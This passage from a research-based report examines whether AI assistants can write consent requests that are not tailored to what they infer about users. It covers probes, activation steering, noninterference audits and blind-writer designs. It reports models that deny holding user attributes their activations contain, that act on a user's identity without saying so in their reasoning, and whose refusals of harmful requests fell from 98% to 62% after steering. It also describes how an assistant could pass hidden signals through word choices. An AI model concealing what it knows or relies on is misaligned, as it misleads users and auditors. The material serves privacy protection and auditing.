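
The evidence so far concerns models that researchers asked to guess these attributes. An assistant writing a consent request has no such instruction, so researchers examine the model's activations to see whether it represents the attributes anyway.

At each layer of the network, the model turns the text it has read into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for many conversations in which they know, say, the user's age group. They find a weight for each number so that the weighted sums predict the age group. If the probe also works on conversations it hasn't been trained on, the activations contain information about age.

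But the model might not use that information. Steering can test this by changing the activations and watching the output. In its simplest form it replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αu

where u is a direction in the activations, for instance from "this user is a man" towards "this user is a woman", and α sets the strength of the push. If the model's answers change in the expected way, that direction affects what it writes.

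In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used both methods on three small open models. They simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user first stated an attribute or did not, then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral and others were stereotypically associated with a group. When the user had not stated an attribute, all three models inferred attributes, especially gender and race, from the stereotypes.

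The models sometimes inferred things about a user that contradicted what the user had said. In one example, a user introduced himself as a man and then asked about clothing design, and Google's Gemma 2 came to treat him as a woman. Some of the models declined to name a user's demographic group when asked, although the probes showed that their activations still contained it. An assistant's denial that it has information about a person is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

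Neplenbroek and colleagues largely countered the stereotypes by steering the activations towards the identity the user had stated. This is encouraging, but it replaces a wrong guess with a known right answer. To write a consent request without the user model, the assistant would need to have no guess at all, and the study didn't steer towards that.

### A user model in 128 numbers

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to isolate the user model more directly. They chose 13 attributes, including gender, income, education, emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user's intentions are benign. Their method works in four steps:

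1. A language model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, one attribute at a time. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer. They call these probabilities the model's beliefs, whether or not they are true of the user.
2. They take the activations h from one layer at the end of the conversation and multiply them by a matrix A, which compresses them to 128 numbers, v = Ah.
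3. A second copy of the same model receives the questions but not the conversation. Another matrix, B, expands the 128 numbers to full length and adds them to this copy's activations, which become h′ = h + Bv.
4. Training adjusts only A and B, until the second copy's answers are as close as possible to the first copy's.

The second copy never sees the conversation, so everything it gets right about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on about 50,000 conversations and adversarial prompts. The compressed numbers kept nearly all the information that probes could read from activations 32 times as long.

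To change the model's inference about a user, they calculated the average difference between the 128 numbers for two kinds of user, such as men and women, and added that difference to the model through B. They did this for 86 pairs of attribute values and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answer changed to the target. For comparison, they also steered the raw activations and pushed them in random directions.

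| Model | Rewriting the 128 numbers | Steering the raw activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The Llama result is the most impressive, and the gap is much smaller for Qwen. These percentages count answers to questions about the user and don't measure how the model treats the user. Holmov and colleagues give some examples of changed behavior, such as cheaper travel suggestions after they lowered the user's inferred income. In a separate experiment with Llama, they changed the user's inferred intent from adversarial to benign without changing a set of harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%, compared with 87% after random changes. The model's guess about who is asking therefore affects what it does, at least in this case.

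### Why deleting the user model is difficult

A developer could use the same tools to delete the user model just before the assistant writes a consent request, but would first have to find it. The easy way is to train probes on sentences that state the attribute, such as "I don't have much money", because the right label is obvious. Holmov and colleagues trained probes this way on Llama and tested them with macro-F1, a version of F1 that weights every answer category equally. The probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but 0.43 on natural conversations, where the target was the model's own belief about the user and chance was 0.34. The drop was almost the same in the other two models.

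Part of the drop may arise because the right answer is what the user stated in one test and what the model inferred in the other. The user's statements were also quite uniform, with four phrasings for each answer. Either way, a developer who deleted everything such a probe could find might leave most of the model's naturally formed guesses in place, while the probe's results indicated success.

Probes trained on natural conversations did better, at 0.70, but they too can detect only attributes that someone has thought to look for. The 13 attributes don't include marital status, so a developer could erase the inferred income and emotional state of the person in the bank example and still leave the model's representation of the divorce intact.

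The other difficulty is that models don't store attributes separately. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other 12 flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of this may be general disturbance, since even random pushes change some answers. But the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly style of interaction were almost the same inside the models. A manipulative request could exploit how much someone trusts AI, but erasing that attribute might also change whether the model classifies the person as dangerous, and so what it refuses to do.

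The model might still assume a default user after the deletion. Holmov and colleagues found that the 128 numbers were very similar for most users, and that their average described a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral person with benign intentions. They suspect that this default partly reflects the conversations they used. If a developer deleted user-specific information by setting the numbers to this average, the assistant would write to everyone as if they were that man. This would prevent tailoring to the individual, but the consent request might still suit some groups better than others.

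A model may also form a guess about the user again after a developer deletes it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports experiments in which one user replaced another partway through a conversation. Even when the switch was unannounced, the model's activations usually shifted to the new user's age group within one or two turns. A model that updates this quickly would probably recover a deleted guess soon after the edit if it could still read the user's messages. The developer would have to repeat the edit at every step as the model writes its request for consent.

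These results all come from small open models, and the experiments by Holmov and colleagues used a single layer and simple linear maps. Better methods may find more of the information a model holds about a person, and removing it may disturb the model's other behavior less. So far, nobody has shown that they can remove a model's knowledge of a particular person while leaving the conversation in its context.

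### Using an identity without mentioning it

In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a model which uses what it knows about a person would reveal this in its reasoning, the text that many current models write before they answer. They worked mainly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which puts the email address of the user's account into the model's context. They gave the model 280 user identities, from prominent AI researchers to ordinary Americans, and set it tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference.

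The user's apparent identity made a small difference. When the user appeared to be a prominent person in AI, Claude's stated confidence that it would do what it had just said it would do was 1.4 percentage points lower on average, and 5.0 points lower when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to respond with suspicion when a borderline request appeared to come from her.

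Zhong and colleagues had another AI model search the reasoning for remarks about who the user was, and it found them in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). They could see only summaries of these Claude models' reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. But their comparison of 24 models shows the same tendency. Older models such as GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of cases, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although the effects on behavior remained. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

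The researchers supplied the person's email address and usually a short memory file with their name and occupation, so these experiments don't show that models infer identity from a person's writing and then act on it. The effects were also small on average and concentrated in people the model knew about from its training. Still, an email address can work as a profile of a well-known person, so withholding the saved memories when the model asks for consent wouldn't be enough. The request can also depend on who the person is without any trace of this in the model's reasoning.

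Asking the model may not help either. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models adapted their answers to a user's apparent identity but didn't report doing so when researchers asked.

### A writer that never receives the person's words

A developer can instruct a model that has read the conversation to ignore it, or can edit the model's activations, but both approaches work only if they block every way the person's words might influence the request. Having a separate model write the request without receiving those words avoids this problem.

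Information theory makes the difference precise. Let X stand for the facts about the person, D for the action description and R for the finished request. If the writer receives only D, then

I(X; R) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, which holds because nobody can get more information about X out of D than D contains, however clever they are. It doesn't matter how good the writer is at inference, and a more capable model doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the writer also receives the conversation C, the limit rises to I(X; D, C), which can be far higher.

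Even without reading anything the person wrote, the writer can still infer something about them from the description. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are going through a divorce. If the description mentions only bank statements and bills, and these tasks are equally common among divorcing users and others, the writer has no reason to put the chance of a divorce above 5%. Now suppose the description names a family-law firm, and 40% of divorcing users but only 1% of the others have invoices from one. Out of 1,000 users, 20 of the 50 who are divorcing would have such an invoice, along with about 10 of the other 950. The writer could then put the chance of a divorce at about 68%.

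The writer gets this clue from a few sentences, which an engineer can read and change before the writer sees them. If the description says "the bills in your inbox" instead of naming the firm, the estimate goes back to 5%. Nobody can yet reliably make such a correction in the activations of a model that has already read about the divorce.

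## How could a system be built to ask without personal information?

In the family-law firm example, an engineer could edit the action description before the writer of the request saw it. Simpler designs have a model that already has the person's information write the request, and try to stop it from using that information. The designs below go roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

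The simplest design adds a sentence to the model's prompt, such as "Write this request without using anything you know about the user." The profile and the conversation stay in the context, so the developer relies on the model to identify which of its word choices depend on the person.

Current models rarely state a private fact when told not to, but the fact can still shape what they write. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that answered routine messages, such as a hotel's booking query, on behalf of fictional users. Each user's memory included records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes or financial distress, which the reply didn't need. When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in less than 1% of cases. But another model, which read only the replies, had the attribute among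 its top three guesses 16.2 to 25.2 percentage points more often than it did for users without the records. A reply could hint at financial distress, for example, by asking whether the company would pay for the room.

A single message would give the attribute away less often than Huang and colleagues' leak rate suggests, because they sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed it. Their prompt also told the assistant to personalize the reply, which a prompt for a consent request wouldn't do. But their test detects only influence that a reader can recognize. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that private information in a model's context affects even its harmless-looking outputs, and that firmer instructions to protect it can make this worse in some models.

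An instruction that works in a simple test can also fail under more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job applicants to interview, using résumés that differed only in details signalling race or gender. In a simple version of the task, instructions against bias brought the difference between groups close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the same instructions. That figure is an average across four anti-bias instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. The gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over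 men.

A commercial assistant's prompt is long and changes often, so a developer can't assume that an instruction tested successfully on a short prompt will keep working after the next product update.

### Switching memory off

The developer can instead keep the profile out of the context while the model writes the request. Under this weakest form of the rule, the model can still read whatever the person has typed today.

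Partial measures, such as sorting or filtering stored memories, don't achieve much. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Their best version reduced the influence of memories on unrelated topics by only 8.8% on average. Fetching only the relevant memories is also unreliable. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that memory systems retrieve many entries even for questions unrelated to them.

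A stricter filter can keep irrelevant memories from influencing an AI's answers, but it can also block memories the AI needs. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions along with stored memories that had no bearing on the answer. The memories inappropriately influenced the median model in 53% of cases. This overstates the problem in everyday use, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any of three answers went wrong. They then tested a filter that passed on only memories close enough in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, the average failure rate on these questions fell from 50% to 0%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

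That loss would be unacceptable across a whole service but probably acceptable in a consent request, because the action description supplies the facts the request needs. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried instructing the model to ignore all memories unless they were strictly necessary, which had the same trade-off between misuse and useful recall. If the developer is willing to give up useful recall for one message, removing the memories is safer than asking the model to disregard them.

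### Editing the user model inside the network

Switching memory off doesn't stop the model from using the current conversation to guess things about a person. A developer with access to the model's activations can try to remove those guesses directly.

Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. They ran a model on texts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. They then changed every activation v to

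v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If texts about men average 3 and texts about women average −1, the edit sets every applicant's value to the neutral midpoint, 1, whereas steering pushes the model towards a particular identity. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every position in the text, so the model had less chance to form the guess again.

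In the realistic hiring tasks, where instructions had failed, the edit typically reduced the gap in interview rates to below 1 percentage point. The largest remaining gap was below 2.5 points according to the paper's abstract, and below 2.4 according to its introduction. The edit also worked when the résumés had no revealing names but mentioned a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using different texts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered the four models' scores by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

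This is the best evidence that editing can succeed where an instruction fails, but the task was much easier than writing a blind request. Karvonen and Marks edited two attributes, each with two values, and measured a yes-or-no decision. A consent request involves dozens of word choices, and the relevant facts about a person could be anything they have typed. A fact like "their ex always did the accounts" has no ready-made pair of groups. The sentence also stays in the context, where the model can still read it.

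Editing also requires control of the model. The researchers edited only open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that rents a model from another firm usually can't change its activations, though the firm that runs the model could.

### A fresh model that receives only the action description

In the next design, the assistant that has been talking with the person only fills in a description of the action. A fresh copy of the model, with no access to the profile or the conversation, turns that description into the request. This requires an extra model call and adds a short delay.

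The personal information can now reach the request only through the description, but the assistant that fills in the description still has all of that information. If the description is free text, the assistant could write "The user is recently divorced, worried about money and responds well to reassurance", and the fresh model could use that to tailor its request. A filter might catch that sentence, but word choice could still carry personal information. If a description has 40 places where the assistant can choose between two equally accurate words, those choices can carry 40 bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion people.

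A form with fixed fields closes most of this channel. For the request to read bank statements, it might look like this:

| Field | Options | Choice for the bank request |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Checking, savings, credit-card or loan statements | Checking |
| Period | Last month, 3 months, 12 months or everything available | 12 months |
| Purpose | Match payments to bills, total the spending, find unfamiliar charges or prepare a tax return | Match payments to bills |
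| Length of access | Once, 7 days, 30 days or until withdrawn | 30 days |
| Copies | None, deleted after 30 days, deleted after a year or kept until the user deletes them | Kept until the user deletes them |

Five fields with four options each allow 4⁵ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different descriptions, so a completed form can carry at most 10 bits. The form needs no field for the risk, because the risk follows from the data requested. For example, every request for checking account statements can include the same sentence saying that they show where the person shops and whom they pay.

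A ten-bit limit doesn't guarantee safety. In the earlier example, choosing between an urgent and a reassuring wording for each person raised agreement from 50% to 70%, and this took only one bit per person. A "tone" field with two options would therefore defeat the design. Each option has to be a checkable statement about the action. Software can fill in some fields from the permission the system is about to grant, so that access described as lasting 30 days does expire after 30 days.

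Even a well-designed form leaves the assistant some influence. It can pick the purpose that will worry this person most, or ask for 12 months instead of three because it predicts they will agree. If a company trained the assistant and the fresh model together to obtain approvals, the assistant could learn to use its choices in the form to signal what type of person is being asked, which is a good reason not to train them that way.

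The form also leaves the timing open, and a free choice of hour can carry up to another 4.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 24). Software could instead send the request as soon as the task needs the data, or at the same hour for everyone.

### Filtering free text and keeping the necessary facts

Agents do many things that the designers of a form did not foresee. For those actions, the developer may have to accept a free-text description and remove the personal details before passing it to the fresh model.

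*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing such details selectively. A language model identifies the text's purpose and collects the phrases that together reveal each personal attribute. The method then limits how much of each attribute may remain, given that purpose, and the model rewrites the text within those limits. To test the method, Shen and colleagues had a strong language model infer attributes from Reddit-style texts in two datasets, before and after the rewriting. The table shows how often it was correct.

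| Attribute | PersonalReddit, before and after | SynthPAI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 75.7%, then 33.8% | 83.3%, then 48.9% |
| Income | 73.6%, then 74.5% | 74.5%, then 60.5% |
| All eight attributes together | 65.0%, then 35.3% | 60.7%, then 41.0% |

Shen and colleagues' method hid marital status fairly well but barely hid income, so someone who is divorced and anxious about money would be only partly protected. They don't claim that it guarantees protection in the worst case. Their texts were also more conversational than a description of an action would be, so the results may not carry over to consent requests, but they suggest that a filter would work less well than a form.

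Filters have trouble partly because facts overlap. Deleting the word "divorce" from a description would do little good if the law firm's invoices stayed in it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, point out that if a prompt describes someone as a student who spends the day studying, deleting one detail achieves little because the model can reconstruct it from the other. Huang and colleagues removed the names of the sensitive attributes from their users' records but left the surrounding details. With the privacy instruction in place, GPT-6.1 Sol's replies revealed the attributes about as often as before.

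The information a filter should remove depends on the task. Liu and colleagues deleted personal statements one at a time from 384 prompts and scored the resulting answers with a reward model. When users wanted a task carried out, deleting health information raised scores slightly, by 0.19 points, while deleting information about relationships lowered them by 14.25 points. For these tasks, replacing health information with an invented value produced much worse answers than deleting it. A filter for consent requests should therefore delete information the action doesn't involve and never substitute false details.

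The request must include some personal facts because they are part of what the person is consenting to. If the person has three checking accounts, the request must identify which one the assistant would read. If that account is still held jointly with the former spouse, the statements would also show the former spouse's payments, and the person needs to know this before agreeing. The request should mention that the account is joint but leave out the divorce.

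Liu and colleagues' system suggests a way to include such facts without showing them to the fresh model. A small model on the user's side removes or replaces sensitive statements before the prompt goes to a larger remote model, and restores the context afterwards. For a consent request, the fresh model could write "your checking account at [bank]", and ordinary software could then insert the bank's name.

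Someone still has to decide which facts are necessary. For their experiment, Huang and colleagues had three language models separately judge whether each of 66 constraints found in users' memories mattered for each of 10 tasks. The models agreed on 94.5% of the 660 judgments, and the researchers checked the remaining 36 by hand. A company could use a similar procedure for each kind of action before any particular user is involved. Models can agree and still be wrong, so it would be wise to have people check some of the unanimous judgments too.

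A filter also needs to catch more than plain statements of personal information. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a paper on agents with persistent memory, includes an editing prompt for removing references, confirmation questions and presuppositions from an assistant's response. In the bank example, these could be "since the divorce", "Are you still worried about money?" and "now that you handle the accounts alone", which takes the fact for granted. Under the prompt, the editor must rewrite a presupposition so that the text is appropriate whatever is true of the person. That is a good standard for an action description, although a description could meet it and still use a soothing tone.

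### One wording for many users

If a fresh model writes each request on the spot, information from outside the description could still influence what the person receives. The software might pass the model the account's email address by mistake, or a company might generate ten drafts and send whichever one a separate system predicts this person will accept. To prevent this, the company can have the model write one text for each possible form and store the texts before it knows who will receive them. When the assistant completes a form, ordinary software looks up the matching text.

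The person in the bank example would get the same words as everyone else whose assistant wants 12 months of checking statements for the same purpose and on the same terms. Each form must have only one text, because if the company let software choose between an urgent text and a reassuring one, it would restore the full gain from tailoring.

Personal information can still influence which form the system chooses and when it sends the request. A rare form can also amount to a personal message. If a company sends a million requests a month, the 1,024 forms reach an average of about 977 people each, but some may reach only two or three. The company could set a minimum number of recipients per form and merge forms that fall below it.

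Wording fixed in advance can still be unfair, because a company could test different versions of each text and pick the one that gets the most approvals. The design also fails when the assistant needs permission for something that none of the stored texts cover. The assistant would then have to do without the permission, or the company would have to use a fresh model and a filtered description.

### Templates that people write and review

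In the strictest design, people write the texts or approve every part of them. If the messages share one template with a phrase for each option, people only have to check 20 phrases and the fixed sentences about the risk and how to refuse or withdraw, rather than all 1,024 messages. A system could assemble the blind bank request from the beginning of the report this way, inserting "the last 12 months" and "for 30 days" into sentences that never change.

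Reviewers can catch pressure that a filter for personal facts would miss. They would reject "tonight" in a request that isn't urgent. They might change "list any that are overdue" to "list any bills without a matching payment", which is just as accurate and less alarming. But if the reviewers' bonuses depend on how many people say yes, they may approve wording that exploits fears that everyone has. The company could give the job to staff with no stake in the consent rate, or to an outside body.

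Even a good template doesn't ensure good decisions, since people in Yan's experiment often approved unnecessary actions after reading plain descriptions of them. The assistant still chooses the form, and a company could choose whom to ask.

The main drawbacks of templates are that people have to translate them, update them when the product changes and write new ones for new kinds of action, and that templates can't adapt an explanation to a reader who doesn't understand it. This suggests using them for common actions where a mistake would be serious, such as accessing bank accounts, medical records or private messages, and using a fresh model for unusual requests with less at stake.

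### When the person replies

All of these designs concern only the first message, but people often have questions before they decide. Suppose the person in the bank example replies, "Why twelve months? My ex always did the accounts, and I don't recognize half of these payments." They have now revealed much of what was withheld from the writer of the blind request. If the assistant that knows them takes over again at this point, the rest of the conversation will be tailored to them.

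Conversation can be considerably more persuasive than a single text. In the *Levers* experiments on political opinion, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking with it. GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 percentage points more in conversation than with the written message, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

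These percentages may not apply to permission requests, and the extra room for arguments may explain much of the difference. They are still a reason to be cautious about letting an assistant discuss its own request at length.

There are at least three ways to handle the reply. The table shows how each might answer the question about the twelve months.

| Design | What the writer of the answer receives | Possible answer |
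|---|---|---|
| Prepared answers | Nothing from this person, because people wrote the answer in advance | Some bills come only once a year. With fewer months, I could miss them. |
| A model that sees only the question | "Why does the assistant need 12 months?" and the action description | Annual bills, such as insurance, might not appear in a shorter period. You could allow three months instead, and I would match only the recent bills. |
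| Open conversation | The whole reply, the earlier chat and perhaps the profile | Taking over the accounts alone is a lot. With a full year I can show you what every payment was for, so nothing catches you out again. |

With prepared answers, a model reads the reply only to decide which question the person is asking, and software then displays the answer to that question. If there are 16 answers, the choice carries at most 4 bits of information, most of which reflects what the person asked. As with the requests themselves, each question should have only one answer, so that the model can't choose between a plain version and a comforting one. The weakness is that some questions may have no suitable answer, such as whether the person's ex will be able to see that the assistant has read a joint account. Admitting this and referring the person to a human would be better than displaying a badly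 matched answer.

A model that sees only the question can handle more of these cases. One model first reduces the reply to a bare question, leaving out the remark about the ex, and a fresh model answers it from the action description and the product's documentation. This step can fail in the same ways as any other filter. The first model also has to turn follow-ups such as "And the other account?" into complete questions, because the fresh model has no record of what came before. But this also keeps what the person reveals over several questions from building up into a new profile.

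The assistant can give the most helpful explanations in an open conversation, where nothing is withheld. If the person says they are confused about the payments, the assistant can respond to that confusion, which may be what they need, but it also learns where pressure would work. Showing the blind request again at the end wouldn't undo any earlier persuasion.

A reasonable system would use prepared answers for common questions and the question-only model for the rest, and would limit the length of all answers. The answers should give facts about the action and leave out reasons to agree. The length limit keeps the model from compensating for missing personal information with more arguments.

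The system should treat objections differently from questions. If the person writes "I'm not comfortable with that", the system should record a refusal and confirm that their email will work as before. Answering the objection would turn the reply into an attempt to persuade them, and a person's reason for refusing is particularly useful for changing their mind. The company should therefore keep that reason out of later requests, and let the assistant ask again only after a fixed interval or when the action has changed.

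## How could anyone check that a request was not tailored?

A company that uses one of these designs may claim that its consent requests don't depend on what it knows about people. An auditor who wants to check this needs an exact requirement. Write T for the action description (called D in the earlier inequality), U for the user model and R for the request. The requirement is

I(R; U | T) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose half of an assistant's users are anxious about money. If all of them get a soothing request and everyone else gets a businesslike one, a stranger who reads a request learns whether its recipient is anxious, which is one bit. If 80% of the anxious people and 20% of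 the others get the soothing version, a request carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether its recipient is anxious. If both groups get the soothing version equally often, a request carries no such information.

The "| T" means "given the action description", so the formula counts only what the request reveals beyond that description. A request that has to name a family-law firm suggests a divorce, but the description already suggests one. The formula therefore allows personal facts that the action involves but rules out a soothing tone chosen because of the divorce.

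A writer that receives only the description meets the requirement automatically, but so does a company that sends the same frightening message to everyone.

### Noninterference

The idea comes from research on computers shared by people with different access rights. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another through certain commands if deleting the first group's uses of those commands from the full history would not change what the second group sees. For example, if the commands for creating and changing a file don't interfere with some user, and the file didn't exist at the start, that user will always get the response that there is no such file.

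For a consent request, the user model corresponds to the first group's commands, and the request corresponds to what the second group sees. Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach doesn't cover people who infer forbidden information from information they are allowed to have. The law firm's invoices present the same problem, and conditioning on T doesn't solve it.

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) connects the 1982 definition to the formula by proving that a program is noninterfering exactly when the measured flow of information is zero, provided every combination of inputs has some chance of occurring. The condition matters for an audit because a system could treat one rare kind of person differently and still score zero on a sample that includes nobody of that kind. *NIFuzz* (2025), which estimates leaks by running software on many automatically generated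 inputs, also uses mutual information conditional on the inputs that aren't secret.

### Tailoring with identical words

If R stands only for the wording, a system can tailor its requests and still pass the check. Suppose the assistants of 1,000 people need the same 12 months of bank statements for the same job. The company has one approved text and a model that predicts who will agree. Of the 500 people the model marks as likely to agree, 80% would say yes, compared with 30% of the other 500.

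| | People asked | People who agree | Rate among those asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| Ask only those likely to agree | 500 | 400 | 80% |

An auditor who compares the 500 messages will find them identical. But if "no message" counts as a possible value of R, R reveals the model's one-bit prediction about each person.

This selection doesn't change anyone's answer from no to yes, and it gets fewer permissions overall. It can still do harm if the people marked as likely to agree are those who rarely refuse anything. The company could also cite the 80% as evidence that people want the feature.

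Timing can change people's answers even when the text of the request stays the same. Suppose half of the people agree 60% of the time late at night, when they are tired, and 40% of the time in the morning, while the other half do the opposite. Asking everyone at the same hour gets 50% agreement. Asking each person at the hour when they are more likely to agree gets 60%.

The assistant can also tailor which permission it asks for, which is easy to miss because T includes that choice. If it asks trusting people for 12 months of statements and wary people for three, and uses one text for each request, then I(R; U | T) is zero for the wording even though the request depends on the person. To catch this, the auditor has to hold fixed the task before the assistant chose an action, such as finding overdue bills in an inbox with the same bills. R then has to cover everything the assistant decides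 after that point: whether to ask, when, for what and in which words.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the auditor keeps the action description fixed, exchanges one person's profile for another's, and checks whether the request changes. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) gives the theoretical basis for such tests. It proves that a hidden input interferes with an output exactly when changing only that input can causally affect the output. An auditor can therefore test for interference as a medical researcher tests for a drug's effect, with random assignment and a control group.

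A language model can write two different requests from the same information, so any check for tailoring needs a control. Guha and others dealt with the same problem in an earlier study of Google's ads, which Tschantz and colleagues review. Guha's team posed as one profile twice and as another profile once. They used the difference between the two identical profiles to measure how much the ads varied anyway, and counted only a larger difference as an effect of the profile. A profile presented as a gay man's received many more ads for nursing schools. Someone reading those ads for signs of tailoring would probably have missed the connection.

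Tschantz and colleagues recommend permutation tests for judging whether a difference is due to chance. Suppose the auditor gets five requests written with an anxious person's profile and five written with a calm person's, and the word "tonight" appears in all of the first five and none of the others. There are 252 ways to divide ten requests into two groups of five, and only one puts all the "tonight" requests in the anxious group. If the profile had no effect, this split would occur about 0.4% of the time. The auditor has to choose what to count before seeing the requests, because any two small sets of texts will differ in some word.

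The auditor also has to decide where in the system to swap profiles. Swapping them only at the stage that turns a fixed description into text can't show whether the assistant chose that description to suit the person. To check that, the auditor needs a second swap at the start, giving the assistant the same task with two different histories and comparing what each person receives and when.

Any design that leaves the profile in the model's context will probably fail a sensitive enough swap test, because irrelevant private information affects even harmless-looking outputs. A failure therefore shows only that the profile had an effect. The auditor would need other evidence to show that the effect made people more likely to agree.

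### The guessing test

The guessing test measures how much a request reveals about the profile the system was given. For each request, the auditor picks one of four profiles at random, with equal probability, gives it to the system, and has the system write the request. A judge who sees only the request then guesses which profile the system had. Because the profile is picked at random, the subject of the request doesn't help the judge guess.

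A judge who learns nothing from the requests will be right 25% of the time. With 400 requests, that is 100 correct guesses on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7. In 95% of such tests, the judge will get between 83 and 117 right, or about 21% to 29%. A score of 160, or 40%, is almost seven standard deviations above chance, which is strong evidence of tailoring. If 40% is the true success rate, each request carries at least 0.08 bits of information about the profile, out of a possible 2.

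A low score could mean that the judge isn't good at the task. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 various subsets of one user's memories and had judges decide from its routine outputs which memories had been in its context. A general-purpose model, prompted to look for the memory in the text, detected 8.2% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that were absent. A much smaller model, trained on Claude's outputs, detected 63.8% of the memories that were present but wrongly reported 31.9% of those that were absent. At the same 2.4% false-alarm rate as the general-purpose model, it detected 14.0%. These results cover one profile and one model, but they suggest that an auditor should train a judge on the system under test before concluding that the system's requests reveal nothing.

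Even an excellent judge can miss rare targeting. Suppose the system tailors only 2% of its requests, or eight out of 400, and the judge gets all eight right. The expected success rate is then 26.5%, well inside the range expected from chance. The auditor would need about 3,200 requests for an even chance of a result above that range. If the system tailors requests only to newly bereaved people, and none of the four profiles mentions a bereavement, the test will miss the tailoring however many requests the auditor checks.

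The swap test has a similar limit. If 400 swaps produce no differences, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the tests resemble real use. For a company that sends a million requests a month, that would be about 7,500 requests.

Collecting more data reduces this problem but can't remove it. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no analysis based only on a system's inputs and outputs can certify noninterference without risk of error, because a different system could behave identically throughout the test and differently afterwards. They prove the same about certifying interference, but statistics can make a mistaken finding of interference very unlikely. They leave methods for detecting noninterference to future work.

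### Inferring attributes from outgoing messages

*InferPriv*, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues that showed the limits of privacy instructions, combines a guessing test with a swap. It has 950 test cases, built from ten fictional people, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks. The assistant writes five replies with the revealing records in its memory and five without them for each case. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, gets three guesses per reply and no list to choose from.

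One fictional user has records of type 1 diabetes, and a coordinator writes to her about a conference hotel. GPT-6.1 Sol's reply asks for a refrigerator suitable for insulin, and the judge's first guess is diabetes. When the diabetes records are missing, the judge guesses only that she is vegetarian. Comparing replies written with and without those records avoids counting a guess as a leak when it was lucky or based on clues from the rest of the profile.

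The table shows how often at least one of the five replies named the attribute, and how much more often the judge could infer it when the records were present.

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy instruction | Inferred, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | +40.8 pp | 0.0% | +25.2 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | +26.1 pp | 0.9% | +16.2 pp |
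| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | +19.4 pp | 0.0% | +16.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | +55.7 pp | 2.9% | +27.4 pp |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | +61.3 pp | 14.7% | +37.4 pp |

An audit that only searched for the attribute's name would have found no problem with two of these models. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason didn't help either. With the privacy instruction, its figure was 29.4 points at low reasoning effort, 25.2 at medium and 28.6 at high.

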